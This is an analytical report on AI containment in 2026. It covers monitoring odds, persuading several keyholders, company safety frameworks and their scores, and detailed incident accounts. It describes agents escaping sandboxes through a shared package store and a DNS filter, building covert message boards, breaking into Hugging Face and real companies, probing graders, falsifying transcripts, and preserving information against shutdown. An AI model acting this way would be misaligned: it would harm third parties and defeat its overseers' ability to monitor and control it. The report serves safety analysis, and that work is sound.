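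Carlsmith also shows how easily monitoring can miss an escape. Suppose reviewers check one in every thousand actions at random, and an agent needs only five bad actions to copy itself to an outside computer. The chance that reviewers check none of the five is 0.999⁵, or 99.5%. If the agent needs a thousand bad actions, reviewers have a 63% chance of checking at least one, but this doesn't help if the agent finishes before anybody responds.

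A technical barrier avoids this problem because it applies to every action and takes effect before the action does. But it has to block the route the AI takes, so it can still fail against strategies that nobody thought of. Broad barriers, such as removing a connection altogether, are the most reliable against unknown strategies because they block a whole class of routes without anyone having to list them. They also remove the most useful options along with the dangerous ones. Carlsmith's pessimism applies mainly to a superintelligent system doing useful work in a complicated real environment. It applies much less to a system that people study for a few weeks on an isolated machine, or to one that is very good at hacking but not much better than people at anything else.

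### Three keyholders

Yudkowsky's unplayed committee games and RAND's shared secrets both raise the question of how much safety a developer gains by requiring several people to agree. Suppose three keyholders must all approve before an AI system gets internet access, and in any one attempt the system has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of persuading each of them. If the chances are independent, the system persuades all three once in 1,000 attempts on average, by the same arithmetic as for three technical barriers in series.

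| What happens when the system tries | One attempt | Twenty attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keyholders decide independently, and all three must agree in the same attempt | 0.1% | 2% |
| As above, but a keyholder who has agreed once never withdraws approval | 0.1% | 68% |
| The system has a 1% chance of finding an argument that works on everyone, and otherwise the keyholders decide independently | 1.1% | 20% |
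| Any argument that works on one keyholder works on all three | 10% | 88% |

Twenty attempts raise the risk from one in a thousand to about 2%, which may be tolerable for some purposes. But the second row shows that the risk also depends heavily on an administrative detail, whether approvals expire, even when the keyholders' judgement is the same. Over twenty attempts, each keyholder has an 88% chance of giving in at least once. If approvals stay valid, the system can collect them one at a time and will probably end up with all three. If they expire at the end of each attempt, it has to persuade all three keyholders in the same attempt.

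As with technical barriers, a shared weakness increases the risk from the first attempt even more. Even a 1% chance of an argument that works on everyone accounts for most of the risk in the third row. Adding a fourth keyholder would cut the risk in the first row tenfold, to one in 10,000, but would only reduce it from 1.1% to 1.0% in the third row and wouldn't change it in the last.

The AI-box games offer only slight evidence about which row is closest to the truth. *AI in a box* includes the view that Yudkowsky probably didn't tailor his argument to each gatekeeper, because he would have struggled to learn enough about them. This suggests a general argument that might work on many people. Tuxedage, who has won as the AI, doubts that any easy trigger works on everybody. It may also be that human players need different arguments for different people but a more capable system would not.

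Besides human psychology, keyholders in a real company would probably share an employer, a deadline and a briefing on what the system can do. If the system had falsified its test results, all three would be relying on the same false evidence, and it would not need to be persuasive. A developer could make their decisions more independent by choosing keyholders from different organisations and giving them separate evidence. It could also keep them from discussing the request until each has decided, although this would prevent one of them from warning the others.

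The 10% could be far too low as well. Yudkowsky won three of his five games, and if each keyholder had a 60% chance of giving in, all three would do so 22% of the time, even if they shared no weakness. Five unrepresentative games are a poor basis for any such estimate, but nobody has a good estimate for a system much more persuasive than a person.

It may be easier to limit the number of attempts than the chance that each one succeeds. In the first row, at least one keyholder refuses in 999 attempts out of 1,000. If whoever refuses always reports the request, and the developer then shuts the system down and investigates, the system gets one attempt instead of a possible twenty, and the risk stays at 0.1%. This works only if the keyholder recognises the request as an attempt to escape and the developer is willing to stop valuable work because of one person's report. The system must also have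 no way out except through the keyholders, and OpenAI's agents did not have to persuade anyone in July.

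## Did AI developers invest in containment as they said they would?

Before July 2026, the leading AI developers promised a lot about protecting their models from theft and much less about limiting what the models could access. It is hard to check how much they invested in either, because the public evidence is mostly policies, outside ratings of those policies and a few reports about particular teams.

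### What the safety frameworks promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Stelling and colleagues, of the rating organisation SaferAI, found that 12 companies had published one and six others had promised to but had not.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all covered containment, mostly as protection of the model's weights. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 listed precautions for its second safety level in six areas, including suppliers, offices and staff. OpenAI described its measures for models of "High" capability in detail and required independent security audits, but gave no such detail for the more dangerous "Critical" level. Google DeepMind matched dangerous abilities to RAND's security levels and explained why, citing among other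 reasons the lasting damage that the theft of a very capable model could do. Meta promised to limit access to a model at its own critical level to a small number of experts.

These measures mainly keep people away from the model. Stelling and colleagues define containment measures as security controls against theft or "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of the company. An agent can do harm outside the company without copying its weights out, so a company could have kept every such promise and still had an accident like OpenAI's in July.

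The companies came closest to promising limits on the model itself when they wrote about losing control of it. Stelling and colleagues score this separately, under "assurance processes", which provide evidence that a model will not cause harm even if it has dangerous abilities. These processes were the weakest part of the companies' plans for reducing risk, with a median score of 6%. OpenAI listed conditions a model should meet, such as being unable to carry out dangerous tasks on its own. That condition relies on the model's limited abilities rather than a barrier around it, and it may stop being true as agents improve. Google DeepMind wrote that it was still researching how to handle its highest level of misalignment risk. Meta did not mention loss of control.

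### Scoring the promises

Stelling and colleagues first published their scores in December 2025. They read only the frameworks and compared them with 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each company got a score on each criterion, from 0% if its framework did not mention it to 100% for the highest possible standard. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed all of it.

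Three of the criteria concern containment measures. The first, worth 60%, is whether the company precisely defines its measures for every level of danger. The second, worth 40%, is whether it shows in advance that they will be enough. The third is outside verification, which replaces the other two if its score is higher than their weighted average. Anthropic, for example, scored 50% for definition and 25% for evidence, which gives 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 25 = 40%. Its score for outside verification was only 25%, so it did not replace the 40%.

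A separate criterion covers the target, meaning how hard it should be for an attacker to get at the model.

| Company | States a target | Defines its measures | Shows they are enough | Containment measures, combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 50% | 90% | 50% | 74% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 75% | 10% | 49% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 25% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 50% | 25% | 40% |
| G42 | 90% | 50% | 10% | 34% |
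| NVIDIA | 25% | 50% | 0% | 30% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Cohere | 25% | 25% | 10% | 19% |
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Magic | 50% | 10% | 0% | 6% |
| xAI | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In its framework, Meta stated fairly clearly what its security should achieve but hardly described how it would achieve this. OpenAI listed security measures in its own framework but did not state how much security would be sufficient. Readers of either framework could not tell whether the company's measures would be enough.

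Amazon probably scored high in large part because its cloud business already had security practices to write about. Amazon devoted nearly three pages to them and named its encryption standards. It also uses mathematical proof to check some critical components. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored highest for its targets, but SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that companies specify containment more precisely than safeguards against misuse. They base this on the best scores, which were 74% for containment and 40% for misuse. The medians were much closer, at 27.5% and 25%, so the typical company was about equally vague on both.

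Anthropic ranked first overall with 34%, OpenAI ranked second with 33%, and the median was 18%. These scores give little information about containment because the three criteria for containment measures make up only 4.4% of the total.

Anthropic lost marks because it described its third-level containment measures mostly as outcomes. An outcome might be that criminals are unlikely to steal the weights, with the company left to decide how to prevent the theft. This approach has some merit, because a list of specific tools goes out of date and a company can tick off every item without being secure. But an outsider can check whether a company has installed a particular tool much more easily than whether thieves are "unlikely" to succeed.

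Stelling and colleagues warn that the scores may differ from what companies actually do. A company may have better security than it describes in public, or it may break its promises, as xAI did when it released its Grok 4 model without the safety documentation it had committed to. California law gives companies another reason to be vague. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation, so every specific promise adds legal risk.

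Two other ratings cover more than the frameworks. The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, used 33 indicators in six areas in its winter 2025 edition. The scorecard AI Lab Watch also looked at what companies do beyond their written policies. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the index also rated Google DeepMind higher. The results differ partly because the other two ratings give credit for safety research and for documents about particular models. These broader ratings help compare companies' general attention to safety, but a company can do well on them with good alignment research and weak sandboxes.

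### OpenAI's defences in 2024

Two years before the July break-in, OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described how the company protected the supercomputers on which it trained its models. OpenAI's top priority was to stop anyone from stealing or tampering with unreleased model weights, because they were its core intellectual property. The document does not discuss the possibility of a model attacking the system from inside.

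Some of the defences would have hindered such a model anyway. The network blocked all outgoing traffic except to approved destinations, and OpenAI used private connections to keep the list of exceptions short. For some higher-risk tasks it added gVisor, software that puts an extra layer between a program and the core of the operating system. It also had an outside consultancy try to break in. OpenAI did therefore invest in barriers that containment needs, though it justified them by the risk of theft.

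Other defences helped only against theft of the weights. Several people had to approve access to the storage that held them, and their approvals expired after a set time, but an agent that wasn't trying to get the weights would not need their approval. Similarly, a network exception too narrow for stealing the weights could still let an agent's commands through.

OpenAI also thought it vital to allow some exceptions to its rules, with other controls to compensate, because research required rapid changes to the infrastructure. It had even used GPT‑4 in the system that managed staff access, where the model suggested which permissions people should request and humans checked the suggestions. At the time, OpenAI evidently saw the model as a defensive tool and had little reason to see it as an attacker.

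Those priorities were reasonable for the models of the time. Anthropic says that language models were essentially chat interfaces in September 2023, whereas by February 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks. A model that can only answer questions is worth stealing but can't do much harm from inside a cluster. The case for concentrating on theft weakened as agents improved, but the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 still concentrated on it.

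Even protection against theft may have fallen short. In a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish argued that companies were behind on this, though he did not think the solution required any new fundamental science. If he was right, the companies mainly lacked effort or time. Ladish directs Palisade Research, a non-profit that demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities to policymakers. Its purpose is to warn about such risks, so his view is one informed opinion and can't replace an audit.

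### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

The best-known promise of safety resources was for alignment. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to align AI systems much cleverer than people. OpenAI pledged it 20% of the computing power it had secured by that July.

Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

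The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company was growing fast. If its total computing power doubled every year (a hypothetical rate), a fifth of the 2023 total would be 1.25% of the total four years later. OpenAI did not explain how much of the promised amount the team would get each year, which made it harder to tell whether the company was behind on its pledge.

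OpenAI's broken promise about alignment is a good reason to discount promises of resources that nobody outside the company can check, even when they include a specific figure. It does not prove that OpenAI neglected its sandboxes, since none of the promised computing power was for containment.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A promise to stop work is the most expensive one a developer can make. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored highest in the SaferAI study for promising to pause if their safeguards were inadequate, but they scored only 50%. OpenAI, for instance, committed to halting development at its Critical level but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. A promise to pause can increase investment even if the company never has to pause, because managers have a reason to pay for security early if they know that weak security will stop a training run.

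Anthropic's earlier policy included this commitment, as Williams and Freund note in their analysis of the new version. Anthropic removed it in February 2026. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

In the new policy, Anthropic argued that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others continued, Anthropic said, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

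Anthropic gave two further reasons in its announcement. First, it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so it had only a weak case for asking governments and competitors to act. Second, one company might not be able to implement the strictest safeguards alone. For example, RAND's fifth security level is meant to stop the most capable state attackers. RAND calls this level "currently not possible" and expects companies to need help from the national security community to reach it. Anthropic could have kept its commitment to pause by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

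In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi objects that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments and had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues provide some support for the second complaint. They report that Anthropic relaxed its third-level requirements on malicious insiders in May 2025, one week before it released Claude Opus 4, which needed that level of protection. They found no adequate justification for the change.

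Other companies loosened their promises too, often with less explanation. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision allowed it to justify releasing a model on the grounds that the model added little to the risk competitors had already created. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar clauses. These clauses keep a careful company from falling behind a careless one, but if every company may match its least careful competitor, then once one company lowers its standards, all the others can too.

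Anthropic's argument is strongest for pausing and for security against hostile states, which are very expensive for a company to take on alone. It is weaker for limits on a company's own agents. If Anthropic builds a better sandbox, the outsiders its agents might attack are safer whether or not OpenAI does the same. Such limits may also be affordable, since Anthropic says it met its third safety level "at reasonable costs". Competition still discourages tight limits because they slow researchers down, but much less than it discourages a pause.

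The new policy covers such limits more directly than the old one, but mostly as advice. A table lists Anthropic's own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. One risk it covers is that AI systems could sabotage their developer, for example by manipulating the training of their successors. Anthropic recommends that developers divide up and restrict what such models can access inside the company, and review the code those models write. Anthropic itself plans to publish details of its models' abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk. It also expects to follow its recommendations for the industry, but does not guarantee that it will.

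A later row covers AI systems that could compress two years of AI progress into one. For these, Anthropic plans ambitious security research and an "eyes on everything" system, which is a form of monitoring rather than containment. The system would record all critical development work and use AI to search the records for threats, including threats from Anthropic's own models.

Anthropic also replaced firm requirements with a published roadmap of non-binding goals. It explains in the policy that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and that a company is more likely to fund work towards a target it has announced. It must also publish risk reports every three to six months, which cover any gaps between its own safeguards and those it recommends to the industry. Outsiders may therefore learn more about weak containment than under the old policy, but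 they can no longer point to a promise that Anthropic will stop until it has fixed the problem. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July.

### People and money

Neither Anthropic's February announcement nor OpenAI's 2024 description of its defences gives a budget or a number of staff. In a security statement for its partnerships with governments, OpenAI promised to "continue to invest significantly" in protection against physical attacks, insiders, compromised suppliers and advanced hacking, but it did not include its own models in that list of threats. None of the SaferAI study's 65 criteria covers how much a company spends on containment, so even a perfect score would not have shown whether a company invested as it said it would.

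The few available details about resources are hard to interpret. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* reports that OpenAI offered $1 million in grants to encourage outside work on AI security. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT‑4 had cost more than $100 million, so the grants were worth less than 1% of the cost of training one model. But the grants went to outsiders, and OpenAI must have spent far more on its own security, so this comparison doesn't indicate its total effort.

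The evidence on staff is weaker still. Wccftech's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, a second-hand account from 2025, reports that OpenAI laid off members of the team whose job was to prevent the theft of model weights and other secrets. OpenAI confirmed the changes and said it needed to adapt to a wider set of threats as it grew. Without knowing the team's size before and after, outsiders can't tell whether this was a cut or a reorganisation.

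Even a published security budget would not show whether a company had invested in containment as it said it would, unless the budget listed containment work separately. This is work the company does only because its models might misbehave, such as testing whether an agent can get out of a sandbox or building offline copies of websites for training.

In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards for training and testing had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. This is some indirect evidence that the company had not already built what it now considered necessary, since meeting the standards would otherwise have cost little. Part of the cost came from new dangers, because the models had become much better at hacking and a barrier that was adequate in 2024 could be inadequate two years later. But OpenAI was running the July tests to measure that ability, so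 it had reason to expect that its old barriers might no longer be enough.

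## What did the AI escapes of 2026 show about the containment in use?

By the time OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, agents at OpenAI had been getting past its barriers for more than six weeks, and staff had noticed signs of this at least three times. In several of the year's other incidents, somebody had given the agents an internet connection or left one in place, so they did not have to break out.

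### How OpenAI lost control of its test

The agents escaped through a service for installing software. Many of OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the agents in them often needed software packages, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a commercial product that downloads and stores packages. OpenAI gave many agents the same password for it. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

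| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 April | Wrote a first file to the package store | Nothing on record |
| 8 May | Tried to reach the internet through the store, and failed | Nothing on record |
| 12 May | Left the first note there for other agents | Nothing on record |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | Around this time, a team saw an agent using the notes and the internet |
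| 26 June | Gained administrator control of the store | Nothing on record |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network | Investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it stopped working | Took the store offline and rebuilt it |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | Had restarted the tests the day before |
| 9 July | Broke into an outside application | Nothing on record |
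| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing on record |
| 19 July | Took over an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated a new alert and began stopping the tests |

The trouble began with tasks that the agents could not finish. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using online documents without internet access. After a long search for alternatives, the agent tried to make the package store fetch the documents. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. They did this using the shared password, without needing a software flaw.

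The internal team that noticed this in late May also saw internet access that OpenAI's rules did not allow. The alert on 27 June gave the company a second chance to act. Responders traced the network scan to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws. They also found that agents were using the package store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. They seem not to have known that agents had taken control of the store the day before, but they had already found a failure of isolation.

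On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the store, responders discovered that the agents had administrator control. They removed the shared password from new jobs, blocked the flaw the agents had used, reported it to the store's maker and rebuilt the store. The leaders of the response still did not know about the message board, although on-call staff had found it eight days earlier. The rebuilt store could still reach the internet. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and a few minutes after midnight UTC an agent was online again, through a different flaw.

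On 9 July, agents broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform, and used it as a base for further attacks. The next day, one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them on a new message board. On 11 July, agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run their first commands on its servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories.

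Agents had used other people's Hugging Face credentials without authorisation as early as 13 May, during an experiment that gave them limited web access. On 26 May they used more such credentials to set up a relay on the platform. OpenAI has found no evidence that this contributed to the July break-in.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in accounts connected with the package store. OpenAI began stopping the tests five and a half hours later, and in that time agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from one of OpenAI's cloud services.

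Nobody had yet connected this alert with Hugging Face. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July.

### How far the accounts agree

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) gives a short, unflattering history of the incident that is right in outline but differs from OpenAI's report on several details. He writes that agents began looking for a way onto the internet around April. The only April event in the report is the file written to the package store, and the first known attempt to get out came on 8 May. He also puts internet access before the message board, but the message board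 came two weeks earlier.

Green says, fairly, that the security team acted only when the store crashed. The full record is worse for OpenAI, because responders had examined the agents' activity a week earlier and decided to let it continue. He also criticises OpenAI for not fixing a publicly known flaw in Linux, the operating system on its machines. Agents used that flaw on 19 July against OpenAI itself, so it played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

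Outside investigators cannot establish what happened before July. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agreed period began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts the investigators reviewed dated from 7 July or later. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

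The evidence of earlier warnings therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. A company has little reason to invent its own mistakes, so the warnings it admits to are probably real, but there may have been others. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report, as Green does, that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

### What the agents were looking for

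METR investigated the attack and found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, intending them to work separately. About 1,200 of them found the new message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The message board defeated an important part of the containment, because it made one agent's discovery available to all the others. If each of 1,200 agents has a one in a thousand chance of finding a way out, there is a 70% chance that at least one will find it. About one agent escapes on average if they are isolated, but if they can share what they find, one agent's discovery may be enough for all of them to escape.

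Impossible tasks again drove much of this activity. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also gave the agents far more room to keep trying than its customers usually get, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do.

METR found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's report describes them searching online for solutions. The agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers within hours, but they expected the scorer to also check whether they had obtained those answers honestly. OpenAI's version did not check this, so their attack on another company did not improve their scores. It is therefore risky to design containment around what an agent is likely to look for. Better protection for the answers,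 for example, would not have removed the agents' reason to attack.

METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so that the command shown was not the one that ran. According to the technical report, no such attempt that OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two findings may concern different logs, but METR's still weakens one advantage AI has over biology, which is that developers can review a record of every test.

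### Anthropic's open connection

Anthropic's incidents involved a much simpler failure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three break-ins that the company found in a review of 141,006 test runs. They involved six runs, all in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. This was a misconfiguration, a mistake in how somebody set up a system rather than a flaw in its software.

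In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional target, so it attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. Each time, it recognised that the company was real but carried on.

In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published the malicious software package described earlier, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. Claude collected the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded the target was real.

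Anthropic identified all three incidents by 24 July, the day after the review began. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. It acknowledged that neither it nor Irregular had properly checked the connections beforehand or watched the logs as the tests ran.

The review missed a fourth incident. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found some that it had left out of the review, including a January run in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. The evidence had been in the company's records for about seven months.

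Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring, but it would be more so if people or another company's model had done the review.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it has since revised that view. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through its run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did little to change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

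Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is plausible because the models used an open connection and mostly basic hacking techniques. It is less certain what they would have done if the connection had been closed. In later simulations, Mythos 5 was the most willing of the tested models to leave its sandbox, so it might have looked for a flaw in the barrier, as OpenAI's agents did.

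The same research gives a reason not to rely on monitoring instead. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. A closed connection would have blocked the package regardless of what the model or its monitors concluded.

### A shared supplier

Meta and Google also had incidents in tests that involved Irregular. Green says Google's Gemini model attacked some websites. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes three breaches at three labs involving one vendor, and treats Anthropic's four incidents as a problem with how tests are supplied rather than four independent failures by models.

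A shared supplier can repeat the same mistake for every customer, so these incidents are weaker evidence of an industry-wide problem than incidents at unrelated companies would be. But they suggest a weakness that none of the companies could have removed by improving only its own sandboxes, because when a developer sends an outside tester an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off, the tester's network becomes part of the containment.

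### The UK tests

The incident at Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) came after OpenAI and Anthropic had both found theirs. From 25 to 28 July, agents in one of its hacking tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its filters for hacking requests, took the other two. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes the institute's finding that the attempts failed and, as far as it knew, did no real harm.

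The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but by then the activity had been going on for up to four days. The institute also had some warning of what agents might do in such tests, because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident on 21 July, four days before the activity began.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The UK agents misbehaved in about 8% of runs, whereas Anthropic's first review found incidents in about one run in 23,500. The internet access may explain much of this difference, because an agent behind a barrier must get out before it can misuse a connection. The tasks and models also differed.

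### Another escape in September

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run found another way to reach systems outside the company. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent got past a filter on DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and questioned an external chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and, according to Green, then paused further reinforcement learning on its latest internal model.

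Such a path is narrow but hard to avoid in an ordinary network. When a computer looks up a name, the name may travel to outside servers, which send back an answer. A program can hide a message in the name and receive one in the answer, much as Lampson's tax program could hide data in its bill. Blocking web traffic does not close this path if the computer can still look up outside names.

OpenAI had been tightening its controls for two months by then. The incident suggests that even a company looking for connections to the outside may not find them all.

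### Who noticed

Some of the agents' activity became known only because outsiders found it. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that researchers discovered OpenAI agents exchanging messages on a public German wiki in June. The agents discussed how to get around sandbox restrictions and how to preserve information if one of them was shut down. When the wiki's administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, an agent created a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ".

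Automated tools alerted OpenAI on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, so The Next Web goes too far in arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic found breakouts only through manual audits and outside researchers. Staff investigated the first alert and let the test continue, the second came after the package store had crashed, and the third came six days after the last known intrusion at Hugging Face.

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But it improved its monitoring during the investigation, using examples from the incident, so this result is better evidence that the monitors would catch a repeat than something new. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June nobody stopped the test.

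### Sorting the causes

Four causes account for most of what went wrong, and one incident can have several.

| Incident | Misconfiguration | Previously unknown software flaw | Warning without an adequate response | Avoidable connection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, May to July | Not the main cause, though many agents shared one password | Yes, at least four in the package store | Yes, in late May and on 27 June | Yes, from the package store to the internet |
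| Anthropic, four incidents | Yes, the main cause | None in the barrier | None known, and nobody was watching live | Yes, left open by mistake |
| UK institute, July | No, the access was deliberate | None in the barrier | OpenAI's disclosure four days earlier | Possibly, if the test could have run offline |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Unclear | Unclear | None known | Probably, through lookups of outside names |

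The table omits the Meta and Google incidents because sharing a testing firm with Anthropic does not establish that those incidents had the same cause as Anthropic's.

The agents needed packages, but OpenAI could probably have stocked the package store in advance and then disconnected it, although some installations would have failed. On 20 July it removed the store from that research environment altogether. The company evidently did not consider the store indispensable, though this doesn't prove that the work could have continued normally without it.

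### Was the containment impossible or just bad?

The agents in the incidents at Anthropic and the UK institute had no barrier to get past, so the incidents provide almost no evidence that containment cannot work. Closing the connection would have prevented the harm or at least forced the agents to find a flaw first.

OpenAI's July incident is a better test of containment, and the result is worrying for anyone who relies on software barriers. Between 26 June and 13 July, agents used at least four previously unknown flaws in one product. Responders closed one route on 5 and 6 July, and agents had found another by 8 July. A developer that repairs flaws only after its agents find them can't keep up at that rate.

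In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) passes on a similar result from a test of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. The tester concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent with hacking skills, because even harmless-looking features such as a display give it more to attack. Researchers at Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute also published a benchmark in 2026 that measures how well models can break out of sandboxes.

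However, not every barrier at OpenAI failed. On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect directly to the internet, and the network filter blocked it. The agent got out through the package store, which OpenAI had exempted from the filter. If the store had been disconnected, none of its four flaws would by itself have provided a route to the internet. The incident is therefore strong evidence against complicated barriers with exceptions, but much weaker evidence against removing connections.

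The best argument that the problem goes deeper than carelessness is that real research systems always have exceptions, and that the September escape happened after OpenAI had looked for them. But none of these incidents involved a system with no outside connection, so they cannot show whether a strict air gap would have held. They are also a biased sample, because cases where a sandbox holds are rarely reported.

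Better decisions would have helped too, although stopping the test on 27 June would not have been enough. The break-in came from tests that OpenAI launched after rebuilding the store, so the company would also have had to keep those tests away from the store. Acting on the late-May warning might have achieved more. The model behind most of the attack was in training while agents had the message board and unauthorised internet access. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication both became more common over one of its training runs. Some of the probing attempts had earned rewards. A leak during training can therefore do more damage than the same leak during a test, because the model may learn to look for others.

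## What have developers changed since July 2026, and what does it cost?

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its own models attack the containment barriers. It paused training twice while moving to this arrangement. Its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. Anthropic has also restricted internet access, although reports differ on how widely.

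### From the break-in to the October restart

Right after the July break-in, OpenAI stopped frontier models from working in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. In August, the company reported that it had restored a more limited way to run code shortly afterwards, and had then decided job by job what could resume. It had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

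By then OpenAI was introducing stricter rules for research. Code that a model writes must run in a stronger sandbox, as must any program that a model's output could compromise, such as one that opens an agent's files. The company also removed shared services that agents might exploit and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active when nobody needs them. Both changes address weaknesses behind the July break-in, when many agents used one password for a shared package store. The strictest rules cover hacking-related work and everything involving GPT‑6 Astra, which OpenAI thought might have reached its Critical level for hacking.

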